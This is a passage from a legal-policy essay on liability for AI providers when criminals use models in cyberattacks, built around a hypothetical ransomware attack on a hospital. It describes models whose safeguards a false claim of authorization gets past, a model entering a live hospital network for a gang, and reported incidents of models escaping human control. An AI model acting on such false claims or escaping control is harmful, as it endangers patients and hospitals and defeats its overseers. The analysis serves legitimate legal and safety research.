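To win a negligence case, the hospital and its patient have to show that people at the provider were careless, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Under product liability, they would instead have to show that the model was defective, and its maker may have to pay even if everyone who worked on it was careful.

### Why makers answer for their products

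Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made the classic argument for this rule in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), after a soda bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. She won on a negligence theory, but Traynor wrote separately that she should not have needed to show negligence. The bottler could foresee the danger and guard against it, while she had no way to investigate how the company filled and inspected its bottles. The company could also insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. California adopted strict product liability in 1963, and most other states followed.

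Much of this reasoning fits AI. In July 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. It argues that the largest developers are best placed to prevent harm because almost nobody else has access to their design choices, test results and controls. Developers also use contracts to pass liability to the businesses that build on their models, even though those businesses can do little to test the models. But the waitress's case was easier than the patient's in one respect, because nobody had used the bottle as a weapon.

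### When weak safeguards are a design defect

In American law, a product can be defective in three ways: it departs from its maker's own design, as a cracked bottle does; it lacks adequate warnings; or its design is unsafe. Hacking victims will mostly have to argue that the model's design was unsafe. They usually can't claim that one copy was faulty, because every customer of a hosted model normally gets the same model, and a warning would not have stopped the attacker or reached the victim.

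Under the Restatement's test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Plaintiffs must name a specific change and show that the provider could have made it, that it would have prevented the harm, and that it would not have cost too much or made the model much less useful.

Weak safeguards can fail this test. Suppose a model will enter a live network for any paying customer, and 100 of every 10,000 such requests come from criminals. The plaintiffs propose a filter that would block 90 of those 100, but also 2 percent of the 9,900 honest requests, or 198. A jury might reasonably decide that this blocks too many honest requests. The plaintiffs would have a much better alternative design if the filter let customers through once they proved that the network's owner had hired them, since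 most of the people behind those 198 requests would then lose only a little time.

This weighing resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence, so in many states a design claim is not much easier to prove than a negligence claim. It is easier in California because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

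### The objection that the model did what the criminal asked

Providers will object that a model that follows a criminal's instructions has not malfunctioned. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a suit over the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. The bombers had made their explosive from fertilizer, and the center's owner argued that the manufacturers should have sold a version that was harder to detonate. The court upheld the dismissal of the case, reasoning that the manufacturers could not reasonably have foreseen the attack and that the fertilizer became a bomb only because the terrorists had altered it.

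But a design can be unsafe even when the product works as its maker intended, as with a car that drives well but has no seat belts. A crime by someone else does not always excuse the designer either. In 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims that Boeing had made cockpit doors too weak to keep out the hijackers of September 11. Hijacking was a foreseeable danger, and a stronger door might have stopped it.

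A hosted model with safeguards is more like the cockpit door than the fertilizer. The provider trains it to refuse to help with break-ins and tells the public that it does. Providers' own reports also show that hacking is foreseeable. A hosted model can write the attack software and help run it, whereas the bombers had to build their own weapon.

The comparison is weaker if the model did something innocuous, such as fixing an error in a script whose purpose was not apparent. As in a negligence case, a safeguard is not defective merely because a criminal got past it. The plaintiffs have to identify a design that would have been harder to get past.

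### Whether a chatbot is a product

American courts developed product liability for physical goods and have usually refused to extend it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom guide, needed liver transplants, and sued its publisher. They lost because the court did not regard the book's contents as a product, though it suggested in passing that software might be one.

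*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the best-known ruling on a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters, killed himself. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying model. The case later settled, and the ruling does not bind other judges.

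In a hacking case, the same distinction would protect a provider whose model had only explained how a type of attack works. It would help the provider much less if the model had entered the hospital's network, because the complaint would then be about what the product did. The ruling on Google would help victims when another company had built the application that used the provider's model.

### Two American bills

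Legislators could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat them as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Under that provision, a provider could not avoid liability just by showing that it never intended its model to be used for hacking.

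Plaintiffs who allege a defective design would normally have to prove a reasonable alternative, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. However, this requirement refers to the provision on careless design and not to the one on strict liability, so courts would have to decide whether a plaintiff could avoid it by bringing only the strict liability claim.

The bill is also inconsistent about whether businesses can sue. It counts financial injury as harm, allows a claimant to be a corporation, and mentions harm to businesses in the title of its main section. Yet its enforcement section gives the right to sue only to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. As written, the hospital could not sue under the bill, although the patient could. The hospital would keep its claims under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict. The bill will lapse in January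 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill covers models that could kill people or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure if they ran without meaningful human control. It declares these models products and lists what a court should consider when deciding whether one is defective. Several of the factors concern misuse:

- whether refusals and filters were reasonably robust against foreseeable attempts to get around them
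- whether the developer verified users and monitored use in proportion to the risk
- whether it tested the model before release in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity
- whether it investigated reports of harm promptly and, if necessary, changed or withdrew the model

Developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. A company that released a model's files would count as a manufacturer. It could not shift responsibility to a user who retrained the model if it should have known that the release would allow such retraining.

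Most of these factors concern the company's conduct, so the bill brings much of negligence law into product liability. That is reasonable for a hosted model, whose safety depends on the people who monitor it as well as on its training. But providers would face some of the same uncertainty about what a jury will expect. Tsalidis would not let them rely entirely on having matched the state of the art. The bill also does not change state rules on financial loss, so the hospital would probably still have to show that the ransomware damaged its property.

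### The EU's Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies whether the software runs on the user's device or on the provider's servers, and its preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. If an application builder puts a defective model into its own product, the victim can sue both companies. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorized representative.

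Neither information nor mere source code is a product under the directive. A patient should therefore claim that the model was defective, not the ransomware code it wrote.

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text said "after December 9", and the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) corrected it. Without the correction, neither the new rules nor the 1985 rules would have covered a product launched on December 9. Models already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules unless the provider later changes them so much that they count as new products.

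#### What makes a product defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, whether it can keep learning, and which cybersecurity requirements apply. Adding a warning does not make an unsafe product acceptable.

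It is uncertain whether foreseeable use includes crime. The preamble says that it covers misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse by a child or by a machine operator who loses concentration. In a passage about presumptions, the preamble refers to use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A ransomware attack is predictable but not lawful, so providers have a good textual argument that it is excluded. The patient can reply that "lawful" appears only in the preamble, which guides interpretation but does not override the articles, and that Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances. A provider that advertises its safeguards also gives the public some reason to expect that its model will not help people break into hospitals.

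The directive's cybersecurity provisions mainly concern products that attackers can break into, such as a records system with an unpatched flaw. The patient might therefore have a simpler claim against the maker of the hospital's software than against the AI provider. A lawyer could argue that a model is itself vulnerable if a false claim of authorization can get it to help an attacker, but that stretches the meaning of "vulnerable".

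#### Evidence and presumptions

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant material, such as test results and account logs. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The provider may have to compile new documents. If it fails to disclose what the court orders, the court presumes that the model was defective.

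Courts also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm. Article 10(4) is more useful against an AI provider. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient needs to show only that the model was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the injury. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union give machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof this difficult, and say that a claimant can use this rule without explaining how an AI system works. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions.

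#### Defenses, attackers and open-source software

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Proving that it did not know of the defect itself is not enough. If it still controls the product after launch, as the provider of a hosted model does, knowledge that becomes available during that period also counts. For example, if researchers published a way around a model's safeguards in March, a provider that had done nothing by June could not defend itself by arguing that the method was unknown when it launched the model in January. Member states may remove this defense. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

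Under Article 13, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security flaw. This rule would stop the provider from reducing its liability by blaming the gang, but only after the patient had established that the model was defective. The victim's own fault can still reduce the award.

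The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a model online is therefore not liable for it, but a company that builds the model into a commercial product can be. Supplying software for free can still be a commercial activity. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) tentatively doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify for the exclusion. By the same reasoning, a company that publishes an open-weight model to attract customers to its paid services might not qualify either. Many such companies also restrict what users may do with their models, so the models may not count as open-source.

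#### Who can claim for what

Only natural persons, meaning human beings, have a right to compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. In a ransomware attack on a hospital, the losses would divide as follows, assuming that the victims prove the model defective:

| Loss | Recoverable under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The patient's injury, medical costs and lost income | Yes |
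| The patient's pain and suffering | If national law compensates it |
| Family photos destroyed on the patient's own device | Yes, for any financial loss, unless the patient can restore them for free |
| Theft of the patient's medical records | Not by itself; data protection law may apply |
| Damage to the hospital's computers and records | No |
| The hospital's lost income and recovery costs | No |

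The hospital cannot claim for its own loss under the directive because it is an organization, it uses its equipment and data for professional purposes, and the directive does not cover purely financial loss. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union designed the law to protect people rather than businesses, and excluded professional data partly because they feared too many lawsuits. The patient's health insurer may be able to take over the patient's claim for treatment the insurer has paid for.

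#### Which countries have adopted it

A directive normally takes effect through national laws, and member states had until December 9, 2026 to pass them. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts, seven that had taken first steps and five that had made no known progress. Germany's parliament then passed a new law on October 8, and the government published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky, who found that Austria's parliament still had no government bill on December 4.

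If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for its delay.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In Europe, the hospital has to rely on national laws about fault. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have covered businesses as well as individuals, and any kind of loss that national law compensates.

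The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about AI systems that EU law classifies as high-risk, and would have made causation easier for victims to prove, without creating a new duty of care. A victim would first have had to prove that a provider had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, and that the AI's output had caused the damage. The court could then have presumed that the breach had led to the output, if this was reasonably likely. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only when causation was excessively difficult to prove.

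If a provider had skipped a legally required test for misuse and its model had later written the ransomware, the hospital might not have had to prove that the test would have changed what the model wrote. That would have eased the problem Gabriel Weil sees in American negligence law. But a general-purpose model might not have counted as high-risk, and then the hospital could not have used the disclosure rule to learn that the test was skipped.

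The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

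The AI Act does not solve the hospital's problem because it relies on public enforcement rather than compensation. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that some members of Parliament see a gap in the law that leaves individuals and European businesses without full protection when AI companies' experiments cause harm. The product directive narrows that gap for individuals but not for businesses.

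The hospital's chances therefore depend on the country. French law fairly broadly compensates financial loss caused by fault. German law generally covers harm to health and property but not purely financial loss, unless the defendant broke a law meant to protect the victim or deliberately caused the harm in an immoral way. However, German appeals courts have treated deleting data from a drive as damage to the drive, which would help the hospital if the gang had destroyed its files.

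In 1968, Germany's Federal Court of Justice also made fault easier to prove, in a case about a farmer whose chickens died after receiving contaminated vaccine. Once the farmer had shown that the vaccine was defective and had killed the birds, the manufacturer had to prove that it was not at fault. The hospital could ask a court to apply this rule to an AI model but would have to prove the defect without the directive's presumptions.

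### The hospital case under product liability

In the United States, the claim in version A would depend on whether the plaintiffs could identify a better way to detect or block the attack. They would need much the same expert evidence as in a negligence case. Version B is harder to describe as a design defect, because the monitoring worked and a human reviewer left the account open. The plaintiffs could argue that a safe system would have paused the account automatically after finding a ransom note, but negligence is the more natural claim. The argument would be easier in a state that adopted the Future of Life Institute's bill, which makes the response to incidents part of the test for a defect.

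Version C supports the strongest product claim if the model would enter a live hospital network without proof that the user had permission. Trusted-access programs suggest that the provider could have built in a check. The patient could sue for the injury in any version. The hospital would first have to convince the court that the ransomware damaged its property, because American product liability law also generally excludes purely financial loss.

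If the hospital were in Munich and the provider had launched the model in January 2027, the patient could use the directive's disclosure rules to ask for the account's logs and the provider's test results. In version B, the logs would show that the provider's software had detected a possible attack, and in version C, that the model had acted on the gang's story. In version A, they might contain nothing that distinguished the gang from honest testers, which would make a defect harder to prove. In all three versions, the provider would argue that the public cannot expect a product to be safe in the hands of criminals, and the court would have to decide how to interpret the word "lawful".

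The patient would also have to show that the defect caused the injury. German prosecutors could not prove a similar link after the Düsseldorf attack, but a civil court applying Article 10(4) could presume the link if it was likely and the medical evidence made it excessively difficult to prove.

If the court awarded the patient €500,000, the provider would owe all of it under the directive, because neither the gang's crime nor the hospital's weak security reduces the provider's liability. In some American states it would owe only €150,000, because the jury in the earlier example assigned it 30 percent of the fault. National law might then let the provider recover part of the money from the hospital, which could end up paying some of the patient's compensation in addition to bearing its own $20 million loss.

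## Strict liability for severe harm

Under the EU directive, the patient no longer has to prove carelessness but still has to prove a defect. Under a broader form of strict liability, the patient would need to prove only that the provider's model caused the injury. American courts already apply this rule to a few activities that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Keith Porcaro's examples in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Tech Policy Press) are handling nuclear waste and blasting with dynamite, which can always throw debris somewhere unexpected.

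Strict liability has become more popular as an idea. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warned in October that it might not work, could limit open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A provider that must pay for any harm its customers cause with a model may prefer to sell the finished service itself. Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

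### Risks that remain after reasonable care

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized Illinois SB 3444, has made the fullest case for strict liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that the core problem with frontier AI is that companies create risks for outsiders without paying for them, and that liability addresses this directly. Weil's summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two gaps in current law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages.

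The first gap matters when a provider has been careful. If a provider takes every precaution a court would require and criminals still use its model to cause $30 million of damage a year, it owes nothing under negligence law. It can therefore ignore that damage when it decides how widely to sell the model. Under strict liability it would have to pay for the damage, so it would sell the model's hacking abilities only where they earned more than they cost.

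Economists describe this as the difference between how carefully someone does something and how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence, gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call it negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would have to weigh the view against the extra danger.

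Weil applies the distinction to AI in a 2026 manuscript, "Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms". Ramakrishnan quotes Weil as writing that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If no reasonable precaution would have stopped the failure, a court cannot blame the developer for omitting one.

Ramakrishnan repeats the point he draws from *Bolton v. Stone*, that the release itself can be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

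This reply works for a model that nobody should have released. But most downstream cyber misuse probably involves models that help some criminals but whose benefits justified their release, and the reply doesn't help the victims of that misuse. Weil's argument still applies to those models, but as an argument about who should bear the cost of a worthwhile activity.

Judges would struggle to adopt strict liability for misuse without a statute. Under the latest Restatement of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Misuse does not fit the first condition well, because an attacker such as a ransomware gang is not taking reasonable care. Courts have generally refused to hold gun sellers strictly liable for a similar reason. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's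 Supreme Court required the danger to come from the activity itself, not from improper use. Ramakrishnan adds that the "common use" condition will be harder to meet as more companies release models that can hack. Weil accepts that applying strict liability to AI misuse would significantly extend existing law, but considers it consistent with the reasons for the abnormally dangerous activities rule.

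### Punitive damages for harms too large to pay for

The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking a disaster too large for it to pay for. Weil would therefore make companies pay in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Courts normally award these damages, on top of compensation, for outrageous conduct such as recklessness. Weil would also allow them when a company's conduct caused modest harm but risked much greater harm. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes the smaller events as "nearly catastrophic".

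Weil would limit the extra damages to cases where the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. Suppose a provider never checks who its users are, and a gang uses its AI to shut down a hospital. Someone could exploit the same gap to shut down a regional power grid. Identity checks would reduce both risks, so a large award makes sense. If the provider could have prevented the attack just by blocking requests that mention hospitals, the award should be small, because that fix would not protect the grid. Weil acknowledges that without this limit, companies might prevent the small incidents that serve as warnings but leave the larger danger in place.

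*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Smaller harms that reliably indicate a larger risk may also be hard to find, and a company ordered to pay a huge award may not be able to tell which precaution it should have taken. Some of Weil's other ideas would need legislation. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil discusses requiring developers to carry insurance and putting part of each punitive award into a fund for AI safety.

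### The Future of Life Institute's bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a second model bill for state legislatures, alongside its product liability bill. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to stretch the Restatement. A developer would be liable without fault and could not argue that its model had acted on its own. The rule applies only to "catastrophic harm", which means any of the following:

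- the death of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage over 12 months

The Future of Life Institute proposes making developers liable at about the threshold where their immunity would begin under Illinois SB 3444. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes proving negligence or a defect as an impossible burden for victims.

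The bill covers only companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run and that control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. The draft puts the number in brackets so that each state can choose its own. Any such threshold will exclude a developer that builds a dangerous model with less computing power.

Businesses that deploy, host, resell or build on a model are exempt, as are universities, ordinary users, and suppliers of data and tools. The exemption does not apply to a business under the same management as the developer. Exempt businesses can still be liable under other laws. If a gang used a coding assistant to carry out an attack, victims could sue the developer of the underlying model under the bill, but would need another claim, such as negligence, to sue the assistant's maker.

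The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to escape or pass on the cost. Terms of service could not force a victim into arbitration or limit the developer's liability, and a developer could not make a business customer reimburse it for damages. But the wording is too broad, because it would void any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for liability under the bill. Liability insurers promise to do that, so a court could read the bill as banning the insurance that developers would need. A legislature should add an exception for insurance contracts.

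If several frontier developers contributed to a model, each would owe victims the full amount and could then seek a share from the others. A separate rule covers developers that release open-weight models.

The bill has no express rule on attacks by users. A developer would argue that the criminal, not the model, caused the harm. Plaintiffs could cite *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), in which thieves blew up an explosives store to hide an earlier theft. The Alaska Supreme Court still held those responsible for storing the explosives strictly liable, because the risk that someone might set them off was part of what made storing them abnormally dangerous. The same reasoning fits a model that can run an attack, but a one-sentence rule in the bill would be safer than relying on a court in another state to agree.

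A single state's law could cover nearly every large provider, because the bill applies if anyone used the model from within the state. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, has supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, partly because he fears that liability rules that differ between states would hold back innovation and hurt small developers. Weil (2025) opposed the moratorium in *The Case for AI Liability*. The bill exempts small developers, but large ones could still face a different version of it in each of the 50 states.

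### The coding tutor and the mass-mail tool

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability covers too much misuse. Besides the coding tutor whose pupil robs a cryptocurrency wallet, he imagines a model that makes sending email so efficient that a malware seller reaches far more computers. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases, even though it had only released a useful product, and it could reduce its liability only by making that product worse.

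The Future of Life Institute's thresholds avoid most such results, since one stolen wallet is usually worth far less than $1 billion. But if the pupil went on to shut down a power grid, the bill would not clearly distinguish the model that taught the pupil from one that carried out the attack itself. The developer would have to argue that the model's lessons were too remote a cause of the harm.

Supporters could instead limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities. The ability to attack infrastructure without human help might qualify, but the ability to send email would not. Ramakrishnan asks how a court would classify the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code. The court would have to weigh each ability's danger against its usefulness, much as it would in a negligence case. This objection is especially strong for hacking, because so many of the relevant abilities are dual-use.

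In response to Ramakrishnan's point about benefits that the developer cannot capture, Weil argues that governments should subsidize useful AI through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what a provider lets its model do. Suppose a user requests code that would save the public $5,000 and earn the provider $1, with a one in 10,000 chance of enabling a $1 million attack. The expected harm is $100, so the code is well worth supplying. A strictly liable provider would refuse, because it would take on $100 in expected liability to earn $1, and a $100 million government grant would not change that comparison. Only a subsidy tied to that kind of request would help, and no government could set the right payment for every use of a general-purpose model. Some of the lost benefit would be defensive research.

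An English judge gave an early reply to this argument in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), saying that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it causes, its owner should not run it. Ramakrishnan responds with the example of vaccines, which benefit many people who never buy them, and which manufacturers have probably withdrawn or underproduced because of liability. In 1986, Congress responded by creating a fund that compensates people for vaccine injuries regardless of fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers similar funds for harm caused by AI agents. A fund could pay the hospital quickly, but it would give a provider little reason to improve its safeguards unless careless providers had to contribute more.

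*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) rejects strict liability for all AI harm but favors statutes tailored to catastrophes. This is a sensible compromise for misuse, because the worst attacks would leave the largest uncompensated losses. Unfortunately, a company is also least likely to be able to pay for the damage from those attacks.

### When the developer cannot pay

To illustrate the problem, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. An advanced regime costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1 percent.

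The developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so its expected liability is the risk multiplied by $5 billion. Society's expected loss is the risk multiplied by the full $200 billion. Adding the cost of each regime gives these totals:

| Safety regime | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
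| Comprehensive | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic regime, although the comprehensive one would save society about $1.6 billion. Strict liability still gives the developer a reason to take some precautions, since taking none would cost it an expected $100 million. The comprehensive regime would be the cheapest choice for a developer with more than $37.5 billion to lose. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at far more than that, but much of a company's market value could disappear in the same disaster that led to the lawsuits.

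#### Negligence and punitive damages

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives the developer a better incentive than strict liability does, because a careful developer can escape liability. A company's lawyers can tell its executives that good testing may save the company from bankruptcy. They couldn't make that argument under strict liability. Ramakrishnan's own figures support only part of this claim. If a court required the advanced regime, the developer would adopt it, because complying would cost $50 million and the basic regime would still cost $60 million. But under Learned Hand's formula, a court should require the comprehensive regime, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million in expected harm. Complying would then cost $200 million, so the developer would choose the basic regime, the least safe of the three, and risk bankruptcy.

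Punitive damages could close the gap if small incidents were common. Under the basic regime, the expected uncompensated harm is 1 percent of $195 billion, or $1.95 billion. If the same weakness had a 50 percent chance of causing a smaller attack first, a court would have to add $3.9 billion to the award for that attack, which the developer could just afford. If the chance were 10 percent, the court would have to add $19.5 billion, which the developer could not afford. Even the smaller sum is 195 times the hospital's $20 million loss, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process.

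#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would work better, as long as the insurer could tell the three regimes apart and charge accordingly. If the developer had to insure the full $200 billion, its premiums would reflect the whole risk and it would choose the comprehensive regime. No private insurer could offer that much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as an amount insurers could feasibly cover, or mostly cover. If the developer had to buy $20 billion of cover on top of its own $5 billion, the basic regime would cost it $260 million, the advanced $175 million and the comprehensive $225 million. It would choose the advanced regime, which is a large improvement but still not the best for society. The law would have to require more than $32.5 billion of cover to make the comprehensive regime the cheapest.

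Insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, which is 1.5 percent of $20 billion. A hospital can insure itself against cyber losses, but that does not make the provider more careful unless the insurer can recover what it pays out from the provider.

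Cyber misuse is also awkward to insure. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) proposes deciding whether to impose liability without fault based on what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Financial advice fails this test because a market crash hurts every client at once and the adviser cannot prevent it. The provider of a hosted model can do much more to prevent misuse, but if a way around its safeguards spread among criminals, an insurer could face hundreds of claims in the same week.

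*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes following the liability rules for nuclear power. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for defined catastrophes, nobody else would be liable, and the law would cap their total liability. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, and having only one defendant reduces litigation. But a cap has the same effect on incentives as limited assets. A developer that owned $100 billion would still choose the basic regime if the law capped its liability at $5 billion.

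American nuclear operators must also contribute to a shared pool after a large accident at any reactor. Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, suggests that frontier AI companies should share any liability that one of them cannot pay, which would give each a reason to watch the others. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government cover the largest losses and charge developers premiums based on risk. It argues that this would be better than Weil's punitive damages because developers would learn which precautions lower their premiums before anything goes wrong. The government would still have to estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened, as juries would under Weil's proposal.

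### The hospital case under strict liability

Under a general rule of strict liability, versions A, B and C would have the same result, because liability would no longer depend on the provider's monitoring, the reviewer's decision or the unchecked claim of authorization. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the model helped cause the attack. In version A, the provider would pay even if no careful company could have detected the gang. In version B, the reviewer's failure to act on a ransom note might still justify punitive damages. The hospital might again have to show that the ransomware damaged property, since strict liability for dangerous activities normally covers physical harm.

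The Future of Life Institute's bill probably would not apply, because the hospital's loss and the single injury are far below its thresholds, as they were under SB 3444. The plaintiffs' best argument is that the gang significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, a harm for which the bill sets no minimum dollar loss. Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on the country's security, economy, public health or safety. The bill adds assets of similar importance to a single state. A hospital with several others nearby probably would not meet either test, but a state's only major trauma center might.

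If it did, the provider could owe the whole loss rather than the $6 million share from the negligence example. The bill does not specify whether the hospital's weak security would reduce the award, or whether the hospital could recover purely financial losses. The attorney general could also seek civil penalties, with no cap on the amount per violation.

Other attacks could also bring the hospital within the bill, which adds up property damage over any 12 months and does not clearly require the same gang to have carried out every attack. If each attack caused $20 million in property damage, the 51st would push the total over the threshold. The first hospital might therefore have to wait months to learn whether it had a strict liability claim, because that would depend on what other people did with the model in the meantime.

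## Duties set and enforced by public authorities

A regulator can act before any attack has happened. It can order a provider to test its models, monitor its users and report incidents, and it can fine a provider that fails to do so even if nobody has been hurt.

### The case for acting before an attack

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation. Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and it costs less to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit. Cyber misuse raises both problems. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example had $5 billion to pay for a $200 billion disaster, and a hospital that never learns which model its attackers used cannot sue the model's provider.

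A regulator can act even when no victim can trace a loss to an account. It can inspect a provider's monitoring across all its customers and act on near misses, for which nobody can claim damages. It can also require monitoring directly, whereas a court awarding damages can only find afterward that the provider's monitoring was inadequate.

In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government, not AI companies. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". As evidence, they mainly cited incidents from that summer in which models escaped human control. Much recent legislation responds to the same fear of models escaping control, and some of it therefore does not cover attacks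 that people direct.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois SB 3444. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

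- evaluate it, including by having testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission
- protect the model and its hardware against attackers

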